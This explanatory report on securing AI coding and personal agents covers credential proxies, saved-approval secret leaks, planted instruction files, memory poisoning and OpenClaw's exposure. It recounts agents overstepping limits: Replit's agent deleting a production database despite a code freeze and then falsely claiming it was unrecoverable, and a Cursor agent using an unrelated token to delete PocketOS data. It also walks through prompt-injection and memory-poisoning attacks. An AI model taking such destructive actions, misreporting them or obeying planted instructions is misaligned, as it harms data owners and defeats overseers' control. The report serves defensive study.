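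It also matters where in a request the proxy inserts the key. Some services expect the key in the body, so Docker has an experimental option that replaces a placeholder wherever it appears. An agent could then expose the key by putting the placeholder in text that the service shows to other people, such as a public comment. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox with a stricter proxy. The proxy inserts a key in only one header and only for exact addresses, and blocks the placeholder everywhere else in traffic it can read. It also removes the key from responses, in case a service repeats it.

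### An approval that covered the wrong thing

In November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in its proxy that made step 4 unreliable. Peyton Kennedy, who discovered the flaw, describes in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* how a developer who approved a kit once could lose a key to a later update.

Docker saved both the service and the addresses the developer had approved, but on later runs it checked only the service. For example, a developer might approve a third-party kit that sends an Anthropic key to Anthropic. The kit's author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, could then publish an update with a different address for the same service. The proxy would find the approval for Anthropic, insert the real key and send it to the new address without prompting the developer.

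The virtual machine worked as intended and the key never entered it, but the host's proxy sent the key to the attacker. The attack relied on a change to the kit's configuration, not on fooling the model, so better resistance to planted instructions would not have helped.

According to PCQuest, the flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 up to but not including 0.55.0, which Docker released on 30 November. Thirteen services shared the faulty code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. The security firm Endor Labs rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*.

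The new version checks the destination before it inserts a key. According to *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Docker now applies separate lists of approved addresses to API keys and login tokens. An old approval that contains no address no longer permits everything. Docker treats it as missing, so some developers may have to approve a kit again.

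Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test key. The published findings don't establish widespread exploitation, but it is hard to rule out from the logs. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) explains that the logs didn't show when the proxy had inserted a key. An administrator would have seen only an ordinary connection that the rules allowed.

The provider's billing and usage records are a better place to look for theft. SC Media advises developers to replace their keys if they find suspicious activity. Given what thieves did with the decoy OpenAI keys, a month without suspicious activity doesn't prove that a key is safe. Anyone who ran an updated third-party kit on an affected version has good reason to replace any keys the kit could use, because upgrading Docker doesn't disable a key that has already leaked.

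Docker had corrected other mistakes in the same part of the product. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published vulnerabilities, includes two from October 2026. In one, the proxy distinguished between capital and small letters in an address when deciding whether to hide login tokens, although the network does not. If the user completed a login, code in the sandbox could use this to obtain the real tokens. In the other, the proxy could forward a credential supplied by the sandboxed code alongside the real one. For some services, the request could then go to an attacker's account, much as in the Claude Cowork leak.

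Docker's release notes for early November describe a related change that stops custom keys from working if they have no destination listed. The credential proxy is still a reasonable idea despite these flaws, since without one every key would be inside the sandbox. But the proxy holds all the keys and checks each request against its rules, so a small error in those rules can expose many services at once.

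### Misusing a key that never leaves

Even a perfect credential proxy inserts the key into every request that matches its rules. If the rules check only the destination, the proxy adds the same key to a request to delete a GitHub project as to a request to read one, so the agent can delete the project without seeing the key.

Docker Sandboxes keeps SSH keys on the host and lets the agent request *signatures*, which prove to a server that the requester has access to the key. Code in the sandbox can't copy the key but can request signatures for as long as the sandbox runs, according to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese summary of a Docker article. Docker limits this by allowing SSH connections only to addresses and ports that a network rule lists.

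Ghosh acknowledges the same limit in Tracekit Box, which "decides who the agent may talk to, not what it says". A permitted service may also pass data on to somebody else, as in EchoLeak.

A proxy with more detailed rules can restrict some actions. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system that inserts a key only if the destination, the method and the start of the path all match a rule. The method is the kind of request, such as reading or deleting, and the path identifies the part of the service the request concerns. A rule could let an agent read a list of payments without letting it issue refunds.

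In Zhao's tests, all 80 attacks succeeded without the system and none succeeded with it. Switching off any one component let the attacks it was meant to stop succeed again. This is evidence that each component contributes to the defense, but Zhao designed both the system and the attacks, so independent testers might find gaps.

This approach also requires a service that uses different methods or paths for different actions. Some services receive every action at one address, with the command in the body of the request, and many databases don't use web requests at all. A rule about methods and paths can't distinguish a harmless database query from a command that empties a table, so the database itself has to restrict which commands are allowed.

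### The Replit deletion

Replit is an online service where people build apps by describing what they want. Its agent writes and runs the code, and Replit can host the finished app and its database. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software executives, spent several days building an app this way and posted about it on X. On the ninth day, he reported that the agent had deleted his production database, which held the app's live data.

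Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran a command on the database anyway. The deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, according to a message from the agent that Lemkin posted.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and it restored the data. The agent's explanations for the deletion, including that it had "panicked", are no more reliable than this false claim, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the actual cause.

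Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and said this should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development and production databases. It also started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing their code, and made the agent search Replit's documentation. Masad pointed out that users could already restore a whole project from a backup.

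Separating the databases is the most important of these changes. Previously, an agent developing the app could destroy the live data, and the only safeguard was an instruction not to. With separate databases and credentials, an agent that ignores the same instruction can damage only test data. Better documentation may prevent some mistakes, but it doesn't limit the damage from the rest.

The agent had legitimate access to the database and sent its command to the right place, so a credential proxy would have made no difference. No outsider was involved, and nobody copied a key.

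The two dangers combined in a similar case in April 2026, described on X by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The deletion erased the production database and its backups.

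Crane said he had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it also permitted deletion. This deletion would have been prevented if the agent had been unable to reach the token, or if the token could only manage web addresses. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the agent had used an older interface that deleted data immediately, whereas other parts of Railway delayed deletion. Railway recovered the data and added the delay to the older interface.

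Both accounts come from angry customers and companies defending their products. But Replit and Railway each confirmed the deletion, and each changed its service afterwards instead of relying on agents to behave better.

### Limits that the service enforces

The service that accepts an API key can limit what the key allows, whether an agent or a thief uses it. Suppose a developer whose app stores customers' receipts wants an agent to test a new way of calculating monthly totals.

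*Narrow scope* comes first. The agent needs to read some receipts, so its database account should be read-only. Anthropic says companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data. An agent with read-only access can still leak the receipts, so the developer should also limit its account to the records the test requires.

Narrow scopes can be hard to set up. Some services offer only one kind of token, with access to the whole account. Others offer dozens of permissions with obscure names, and developers often grant more than they need after a restricted token fails. A service can help by making narrow access the default and showing plainly what each token can delete.

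*Short lifetimes* limit how long a stolen key works. The token in a Claude Cowork session is short-lived, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login. Long-lived keys are also hard to replace, because people forget where they have used them. In April 2026, Daytona (2026), another company that rents out sandboxes, told some customers to replace exposed keys, including those in automated build systems. If each agent has its own key, the owner can revoke one without stopping everything else. A short lifetime does little to limit an agent that is still running, since it can delete something in seconds.

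*Separate test and production accounts* keep a mistake in testing away from live data. The credentials have to be separate too. If a token for the live system is in a file that the test agent can read, as at PocketOS, the agent can use it to reach the live system. Copying live customer data into the test database also removes much of the benefit, because a leak from either database then exposes the same people.

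*Spending limits* cap the bill but don't protect data. If a thief uses up a key's $20 daily limit every day for 30 days before anyone notices, the owner loses $600. A fixed balance of $50 caps the loss at $50, but the agent also stops working when the balance runs out. The service should enforce the limit, since a limit in the agent's own settings doesn't apply to someone who has copied the key.

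*Delayed deletion* gives people time to notice a mistake. The service hides deleted data from the app at once but keeps it for a few days before erasing it. The agent's key must not let it shorten the delay or erase the backups, or the protection fails. The service also needs to keep earlier versions, because an agent can destroy data by overwriting it.

Some actions can't be reliably undone. A payment may be impossible to recover, and a recipient may read an email within seconds. For these actions, the service can require confirmation that the agent can't give itself. A confirmation link sent by email offers little protection if the agent can read the mailbox and click the link. A prompt on the user's phone is better if it shows the recipient and the amount instead of just asking for general approval.

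Ghosh's system applies this idea to network connections. If an agent tries to contact an unlisted address, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it, and no program in the virtual machine can approve it instead. Because of approval fatigue, a service should reserve this step for actions that are serious and rare.

| Control | If someone copies the key | If the agent misuses the key |
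|---|---|---|
| Credential proxy | Keeps the key away from the agent, so there is nothing to copy in the sandbox | Blocks only requests that its rules don't allow |
| Narrow scope | The thief gets only the permitted actions | The service rejects everything else |
| Short lifetime | The key soon stops working | Little effect during the task |
| Separate test account | The thief reaches only test data | Mistakes affect only test data |
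| Spending limit | Caps the bill | Caps the bill |
| Delayed deletion | The owner can recover deleted data, but not secrecy | The owner can recover deleted data |
| Independent confirmation | Stops the actions that require it | Stops the actions that require it |

The credential proxy and the short lifetime mainly protect against copying, while the other controls protect against both dangers because the service applies them to every request. If a developer has time for only one change before connecting an agent to a live database, narrowing the account's permissions will usually help most. The proxy is more urgent when the only available key gives access to a whole account.

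### The agent's own identity or the user's

To apply these limits, a service has to know who is making a request. Developers disagree about whether an agent should act as its user or have its own identity.

An agent that inherits the user's permissions can't open anything the user can't, as with connectors. This approach is also simple, because the company doesn't have to create a new account for every agent, and the agent's access changes when the employee changes jobs.

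The disadvantage is ambient authority. If an employee can delete the customer database, so can an agent they use only to total some receipts. The service's log may also show only the employee's name, so an investigator can't tell whether the person or the agent deleted a record. Revoking the shared access stops both from working.

An agent with its own identity can have a smaller set of permissions, a separate entry in the log and a key that the company can revoke separately. These advantages depend on somebody choosing the permissions well. If a company gives a shared agent access to every department's files, an employee may ask it for a document they aren't allowed to see. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with a colleague in place of an outside attacker. A company may also accumulate hundreds of agent accounts that nobody remembers to close.

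LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers two ways to give code in a sandbox access to LangChain's own service. The code can inherit the caller's current permissions, limited to those LangChain allows the caller to pass on, or the developer can list the permissions explicitly. In both cases, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credentials.

Anthropic suspects the answer may be a blend of the two approaches. One way to combine them is to allow an action only if both the user and the agent have permission. The agent then can't open a folder that is closed to the user, or delete the customer database just because the user can. The service can also record both names in its log. This approach requires services to recognise that one party is acting for another. Many currently can't, and it gets harder when one agent passes work to a second.

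Standards bodies are still working on this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a project on the identity and authorisation of software agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, it asked for views on whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task, and how to link it to the person who authorised the work. The paper sets no rules, but the project may eventually produce a common method.

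The Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners give more direct advice in their 2026 guidance. They favour giving each agent a verified identity, credentials that expire quickly and no more access than the task needs. They also say that a person should approve actions with serious consequences, and that the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Companies are not required to follow the guidance.

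Giving the agent a separate identity would have protected Lemkin's records only if Replit had also given the agent fewer permissions. An agent with its own account and full control of the production database could still have deleted them, although the log would have shown more clearly which account did it.

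## Agent settings, instructions and memory copied between machines

A credential proxy keeps a key from the agent only if nobody gives the agent the key another way. Developers often type a password into a command or paste it into the conversation, and the harness may save it in a file. Agents also save instructions and notes for later sessions. Anyone who copies these files to another computer, or publishes them with a project, passes on the instructions and notes along with any saved secrets.

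### The files an agent leaves behind

Coding agents keep most of their state in ordinary text files, some in the project folder and some in the user's home folder.

| File | What it contains | What happens in later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Saved approvals | Commands that the user has allowed permanently | The harness runs matching commands without asking |
| Shared settings | Rules and hooks for everyone who works on the project | The harness applies them once the user trusts the folder |
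| Instruction files | Guidance for the agent, often written by people | The harness adds the text to the model's input at the start |
| Memory | Notes about the user and the work, often written by the agent | The harness loads all the notes or searches for relevant ones |
| Transcripts | The conversation, with commands and their output | Usually nothing, unless the user resumes the session |

Saved approvals and shared settings control the harness, so copying them to another machine can give an agent permissions that nobody granted there. Instruction files and memory only influence the model, but can do so in every session. A transcript is mostly just stored on disk, but it may contain every password that came up during the work. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, a software security company, found secrets in published transcripts, memory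 files and deployment notes.

Many of these files are copied through Git, the program most developers use to record versions of a project. The project and its history form a *repository*, and each saved version is a *commit*. *Cloning* a repository copies it and its history to another computer. Some agent files are meant to be in the repository. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* explains that these include Claude Code's shared settings, so anyone who clones the project gets them too.

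Cloud storage services such as Dropbox and OneDrive normally copy everything in a synced folder, including files that Git ignores. Many code editors can also sync their settings through the user's account. If those settings list commands that an agent may run without asking, a permission granted on one computer can take effect on every computer that syncs them.

### How a saved approval exposes a key

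When Claude Code asks to run a command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves a rule to a file in the project folder and stops asking about matching commands. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains that the rule can be a pattern, such as any command that begins with "npm test", or one exact command. If the exact command includes a database password, the file will contain it in plain text.

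From 1 to 3 November 2026, Apiiro searched public GitHub for copies of this file and found 104,185 in 103,617 repositories, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format or was a password or token next to the address of a public server. An AI reviewer also had to agree that the value was a secret. Of the copies, 1,122 contained at least one secret, or about 1.1%.

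Press reports give different totals because Apiiro counted in stages.

| What Apiiro counted | Different secrets | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the saved-approvals file | 1,379 | 1,105 |
| Older versions of the file, excluding secrets still in a current copy | 734 | 509 |
| All of these, plus shared settings and saved transcripts | 2,539 | 1,994 |

The figure of 1,105 repositories therefore covers secrets that anyone could read in the current version of the file, while the figure of 1,994 also includes those Apiiro found elsewhere. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) correctly reports 1,160 secrets outside the current files, but gives the number of files, 1,122, as the number of secrets inside them.

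More than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database. The most serious included a database company's own cloud key with administrator access and the owner's password for a medical-records database. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 models. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* notes that the harness, not the model, is the cause, so a more careful model would not necessarily fix it.

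Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, though one organisation it warned confirmed that its key was live. According to Infobae, a separate GitGuardian count of everything users uploaded between January 2025 and 7 November 2026 found 31,088 different credentials, of which 5,343, or about 17%, worked when GitGuardian detected them. Monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian doesn't know why, so it's hard to say whether the decline will last.

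### Why the ignore rule stayed on one machine

Claude Code has a safeguard meant to stop Git from recording saved approvals. When it first saves one inside a repository, it also sets up an *ignore rule*, which makes Git skip untracked files with a matching name. It adds the rule to the user's personal list, which applies to every project, but only for that user on that computer. A rule in the project's own `.gitignore` file would travel with the project once someone committed it.

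The rule is not triggered if Claude Code writes the file in an ordinary folder that the developer later turns into a repository. If someone has already committed the file, Git keeps recording changes to it regardless of the ignore rules.

The personal list also doesn't protect a copy of the project on another machine. A clone leaves out the ignored file because it contains only committed files, but a synced folder or a copied disk includes it. Unless Claude Code has already added its rule on the second machine, Git won't ignore the file there, and the password will enter the history the next time the developer commits everything in the folder.

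Claude, rather than the developer, may be making the commit. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories, a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file. Apiiro infers from this that Claude often commits the file. The co-author line shows that Claude took part in the commit, but not whether the developer had asked it to include the file.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued on Hacker News (a discussion forum unrelated to The Hacker News) that people must have created the exposed copies by hand, because Claude Code excludes the file when creating it. GitGuardian disagreed because, in the about 3,000 cases it examined, every secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt produces.

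GitGuardian's evidence suggests that Claude Code wrote the rules, but it doesn't show how the files got into Git. In many cases, Claude Code could have created the file in an ordinary folder that later became a repository. Whatever the cause, Anthropic could keep many of these files out of Git by also adding the ignore rule to each project's `.gitignore` file.

Cherny said Anthropic was looking into prevention, including basic secret scanning and a change that would let auto mode catch such commands. He also recommended auto mode over saved rules, but agreed with a reader who pointed out that auto mode could expose secrets in the same way. According to iTnews, users had been reporting the problem since August 2025.

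### Deleting the file and revoking the key

Deleting a file from a public repository leaves any password it contained in the repository's history. The 734 secrets in older versions were usually there because a developer had deleted the file that contained them. Apiiro also found the same secrets in 211 *forks*, copies of a repository under other people's accounts, which the original owner can't edit.

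Rewriting the history doesn't solve this either. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes how the researcher Sharon Brizinov searched for secrets in commits that developers had tried to remove. GitHub Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, had logged those commits.

The file also gets into published software. Lakera, another security company, explains in *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* that a developer who publishes a project as a package on npm, a public registry, may publish the saved approvals with it. Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428 of them, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Thirty-three of the files contained credentials. GitGuardian found a further 613 secrets in public Docker images, which are packaged copies of software. One Cloudflare token was in 559 versions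 of a single image.

The owner can't find and delete all these copies. Revoking the key disables it in every copy, because the service then rejects it wherever the request comes from. Apiiro therefore advises developers to replace every credential the file has ever contained before they clean up the repository.

Many owners are slow to do this. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2024* (2024) found that 90% of valid exposed secrets remained active for at least five days, even after GitGuardian had notified the author. The figure is old, but five days is far longer than the bots in the Stony Brook experiment needed. In Apiiro's count, half of the affected repositories had been exposing a secret for at least 217 days.

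A key in a saved approval is at risk even on a computer that never publishes anything. In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm packages and searched its victims' files for keys and other secrets. It is therefore sensible to replace the key and delete the old rule even if the project is private.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Files can also carry an attacker's instructions onto a machine. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a coding agent from installing a malicious package on a customer's computer. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file that nobody remembered creating. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* explains that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. Operating systems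 warn users before running a downloaded program, but they don't treat text files as programs.

Gal Weizman and Omer Samet of Forever tested the file on Codex, its apparent target. Codex followed its instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Most tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. The attack also changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so it affected later Codex sessions in other projects.

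For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, designed to expose the user's login token. It worked about 50% of the time, and a captured token let them take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run code during the same session.

The two rates don't show that Claude Code is twice as safe as Codex, because real attackers wrote one file, researchers wrote the other, and the attacks had different goals. Weizman and Samet did find Claude much harder to fool, but Help Net Security's account doesn't give the number of attempts, the model versions or the permission settings. The settings matter a good deal because Codex's default profile lets commands write only to the workspace, and changing settings for the whole computer should require more access than that.

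Forever sells software that monitors agents, so it benefits from alarming results. It found that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but this figure describes only those customers, not developers in general. The original file is still good evidence that attackers are trying this method, because it turned up on a real computer.

Help Net Security quotes no response from OpenAI or Anthropic. The researchers argue that neither company has anything to patch, since an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. This seems too generous, because an agent needs to read project guidance, but that guidance shouldn't be able to change permissions for every other project. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve the kind of settings change that Forever's attack needed. A harness could also require that approval to come from outside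 the agent.

Folder trust is another weak point because the user's decision also covers files that arrive later. Codex follows an instruction file only in a trusted folder, but the Downloads folder qualifies once the user has worked there. Codex will then also follow an instruction file that arrives there a month later.

Users can avoid this attack by never starting an agent in the Downloads folder. The researchers also advise reading any instruction file that came from someone else, checking the agent's settings for unfamiliar addresses, and leaving prompts and sandboxes on. Anyone who finds a planted file should replace their login token.

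### Instructions that return at every start

An injected instruction normally stays in the model's input only until the session ends. In *memory poisoning*, the instruction gets into state that the agent saves and the harness later reloads. For example, the white line in the receipt could make an agent record a false "preference" about where to send monthly reports, which would remain even after the user deleted the receipt.

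Anthropic expects this risk to grow as agents keep more state between sessions, including memory, instruction files, mounted work folders and the files that scheduled agents use to track their work. It compares the result to conventional intruders leaving something behind so they can return. Anthropic wants more classifiers that check saved state when a session starts, but these could miss an ordinary-looking note just as they miss an ordinary-looking email.

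How often a poisoned note takes effect depends on how the agent loads it. The harness adds an instruction file to every session in the folder. Larger memory systems search for notes that resemble the user's request. They convert the request and each note into lists of numbers, called vectors, and compare them. If *q* is the vector for the request and *v* is the vector for a note, their similarity is

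(*q* · *v*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which is highest when the vectors point in the same direction. The system adds the notes with the highest scores to the model's input. The formula measures only how closely the subjects match. It doesn't consider who wrote the note, or whether the note should influence the task. A poisoned note can therefore have no effect for months, until the user asks about something related.

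*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of such notes in three memory systems and in OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's machine. In one test, a malicious user first planted harmless-looking background, such as a fictional project, and later made a harmful request that seemed to fit it. These attacks succeeded about 20% of the time with memory, compared with 3.1% without it.

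The result shows that stored text can change what an agent does later, even if the text contains no explicit instruction. But the attacker here was the user, trying to get around the model's safety training, so the result doesn't measure how often a stranger's receipt could get a note into memory or how often the agent would obey it.

Memory also caused problems without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues gave agents truthful notes about users' personalities, such as impatience or a preference for minimal effort. These notes affected the settings the agents chose when using tools for unrelated work, including settings that mattered for safety. The failure rate rose from 5.1% without memory to more than 50% with it. A review that looks only for hostile text would miss these notes because they contain nothing malicious.

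Zhang and colleagues built MemGate, a small filter that sits between the memory store and the model and checks whether a note suits the current request. On OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the success rate of the memory attacks from 16.8% to 4.4%, and the agent did slightly better on a test of useful recall. These are the developers' own results. MemGate still lets some attacks through, so it can't serve as a security boundary.

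### Three machines and one synced folder

The following example is inferred from how these programs work, not taken from a recorded attack. A developer keeps the receipts app in a cloud folder that syncs to three machines and runs an agent on each machine.

| Machine | What limits the agent | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Work laptop | A sandbox with no network access | The project folder |
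| Home desktop | Nothing beyond the developer's own permissions | SSH keys, cloud keys and a logged-in mailbox |
| Rented server | Nothing, and it runs every night unattended | The live database of customers' receipts |

Suppose the developer, working on the laptop, permanently approves a command that contains the database password. Claude Code saves the command to a file in the project folder, and the cloud service copies that file to the desktop and the server. Git is set to ignore the file on the laptop but not on the desktop, so when the developer commits the whole folder from the desktop and publishes it on GitHub, the password becomes public.

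The developer notices and deletes the file on the laptop. The cloud service then deletes it from the other two machines, but may keep an earlier version for some weeks. The desktop's Git history and GitHub still have the password, and so does anyone who cloned the project in the meantime. Changing the password at the database makes all these copies useless.

The approval is also a problem because the developer granted it on a machine where a sandbox limited what the command could do. If the agent on the desktop accepts the copied rule, it runs the same command without a prompt or a sandbox.

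Suppose the agent on the laptop reads the receipt with the white line and copies the instruction into the project's memory file. The sandbox allows this because the file is in the project folder. The agent has no network access, so the instruction can't make it send anything from the laptop, and the developer sees nothing wrong.

Within minutes, the cloud service copies the memory file to the desktop. The agent there, which can read the cloud keys and contact any address, loads the file at its next start. That night, the server's agent, which has access to the live database, loads the same file while nobody is watching. The laptop's sandbox has worked correctly, but it limits only what programs do on the laptop. Any file that leaves the sandbox can influence an agent with more access, so the possible damage across the whole group depends on the least protected machine.

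Deleting the memory file works better against the instruction than against the password, because an instruction does nothing unless an agent loads it. The developer still has to stop all three agents first. Otherwise, one may write the instruction back from its current session, or a machine that was offline may upload its old copy.

### Keeping secrets and permissions from travelling

The simplest way to protect a secret is to keep it out of the agent's files. Apiiro recommends storing it in a secrets manager and referring to it in commands through an *environment variable*, a named value that the operating system passes to a program. A saved approval then contains only the variable's name. Apiiro also suggests approving patterns instead of exact commands, which permits more. For example, allowing every command that begins with the name of a download tool would keep the secret out of the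 file, but would also let the agent contact any address without asking.

Scanners catch some of the secrets that get through. GitHub (2026) offers a preview feature that lets a coding agent, at the developer's request, check changes for secrets before committing them. But many scanners look for known key formats, which an ordinary password in a command doesn't have. Of the 1,122 files in Apiiro's count, the popular scanner gitleaks found 564 and TruffleHog, also popular, found 643. Both missed the same 215.

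Teams can block the file by name without having to recognise the secret in it. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends adding the file to each project's `.gitignore`, then setting a push rule that makes GitLab's server reject any upload that adds the file. The push rule works even if a developer's computer has the wrong settings. It checks only new files, so teams have to remove existing copies first. A rule set for a group of projects doesn't apply to projects that already exist.

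A cloud folder needs its own exclusions. The receipts app's code and test data can sync, while saved approvals, transcripts and memory stay on the machine where the agent created them. The drawback is that the agent can't remember yesterday's work on another computer. A user who wants it to could sync a few short notes they have read, leaving out everything the harness treats as permission.

Teams usually have to copy instruction files between machines because everyone relies on them. These files are safer in Git than in a synced cloud folder, because Git shows exactly what changed, while most cloud folders just replace the old file. The team can then review changes to instructions as it reviews changes to code, with one person proposing a change and another approving it. The agent shouldn't be able to approve its own edits.

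Giving each machine its own keys helps, as it does with agents. If the desktop and the server use different database passwords, the developer can revoke the desktop's without stopping the server's nightly job. Each key has to stay in its own machine's keychain, since a synced file with all of them would remove the benefit by copying every key to every machine.

The developer should also have to mark a folder as trusted separately on each machine. Trusting the receipts project is a reasonable risk on the laptop because of the sandbox, but on the desktop it exposes the mailbox and the cloud keys. If the harness stores its list of trusted folders in a synced file, a folder trusted on the laptop is automatically trusted on the desktop too.

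Asking the user to approve the files on each machine doesn't protect against later changes. A harness could save a fingerprint of the approved settings and instruction files, and ask again when the files no longer match it. Docker's proxy needed a similar correction because it stored which service a developer had approved but not the address. In a project whose instructions change every day, frequent prompts would cause approval fatigue, so the harness should show only what changed. On the rented server, where nobody can answer a prompt at night, the agent should keep using the last approved version until the developer reviews the new one.

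## OpenClaw, an always-on personal agent

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that deliberately connects a user's devices, accounts and chat apps, whereas the three machines in the synced-folder example exposed one another by accident. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented server and takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history, with about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks) by 26 August 2026.

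Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* describes a typical job, in which the agent watches a mailbox for security notices and sends a Telegram message when one concerns a product the user runs. This requires it to read mail, remember which products matter, start work without being asked, and send messages. OpenClaw can also run shell commands, edit files, operate a browser and install new skills. Perry (2026) points out in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* that organisations used to secure these kinds of access separately. Microsoft 365 Copilot could read a mailbox but couldn't run shell commands on the user's computer. Claude Code could run them, but a developer usually had to start it. OpenClaw combines these kinds of access, so an attacker who plants one instruction can use all of them.

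### From a chat message to a shell command

At the centre of OpenClaw is the *gateway*, a program that runs in the background all the time. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* gives its tasks as routing messages, checking who is connecting and keeping track of conversations. Suppose the user is on a train and texts the agent to add up October's receipts. Pirch and colleagues describe the steps that agents of this kind go through:

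1. The chat app delivers the message to the gateway, which checks the sender. By default, OpenClaw sends a stranger a short pairing code and ignores the message until the owner approves the code.
2. The harness collects the conversation so far, relevant memories, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. It combines these with the message to form the model's input.
3. The model outputs a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox for receipts.
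4. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input.
5. The model outputs another tool call, such as a shell command that adds up the amounts. The loop continues until the task is finished or the agent reaches its limit on steps.
6. The gateway sends the total back through the chat app.

The pairing check in step 1 applies only to people who message the agent. In step 4, the model also reads receipts emailed by shops, none of which went through pairing. If a receipt contains the white line and the model follows it, the attacker can choose the command that runs in step 5. OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026 warns about this attack. It also says that commands run on the owner's computer without an approval prompt by default, and that the sandbox is optional.

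OpenClaw can also start tasks without a message, through scheduled jobs and a regular "heartbeat" that wakes the agent to look for pending work. A scheduled job continues after the conversation that created it ends, so a planted instruction that creates one can keep causing harm for weeks. OpenClaw lets only the owner use the scheduling tool in chats, and recommends switching the tool off for any agent that reads untrusted content.

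The gateway can also control other devices, which OpenClaw calls *nodes*. Once the owner has paired a Mac with the gateway, the agent can run commands on that Mac, even if the agent itself runs on a rented server. The owner approves the device once, and individual commands need no further approval unless the Mac's settings require it.

### Exposed gateways

By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on and requires a login. Owners who want to reach it from elsewhere have to open it to a network. This is risky because anyone with the gateway's shared token or password always gets full control through its web interface.

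An owner may also expose the gateway by accident. If the gateway runs in Docker on a rented server, its traffic passes through Docker's own network rules, so the owner's firewall rules for the server may not cover it. A *reverse proxy*, which forwards web traffic from outside to a program on the same machine, can make every visitor look like a local user. Earlier versions of OpenClaw could trust such visitors automatically. OpenClaw now treats connections through a proxy the owner hasn't listed as remote, and refuses them if logins are switched off.

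University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious web page steal the gateway's token after the owner clicked a link, then take over the gateway within milliseconds. Even gateways that refused connections from other computers were vulnerable, because the owner's own browser made the connection. Researchers at the firm DepthFirst found the flaw, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.1.29 in late January 2026. The details became public on 3 February. The university knew of no confirmed widespread attacks.

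### Keys in ordinary files

An agent that works while its owner is asleep needs keys it can use without the owner's help. OpenClaw keeps its state in one folder in the owner's home directory. According to its documentation, the folder can contain WhatsApp logins, API keys for the model, access tokens for other services and transcripts of private conversations. The documentation advises owners to assume that anything in the folder may contain secrets.

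OpenClaw recommends file permissions that let only the owner's account open the folder. This keeps out other people with accounts on the same computer, but it doesn't stop malware the owner has installed, or the agent's own shell commands when they run without a sandbox.

Version 2.0 added a local store for secrets. *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of an article in The Register, reports that the store does not encrypt secrets on disk. Encryption would help if a thief copied the disk or a backup, but it would help less on a running computer, because the gateway has to decrypt the secrets to use them and the agent may be able to do whatever the gateway can. A credential proxy on another machine would keep the secrets off the agent's computer.

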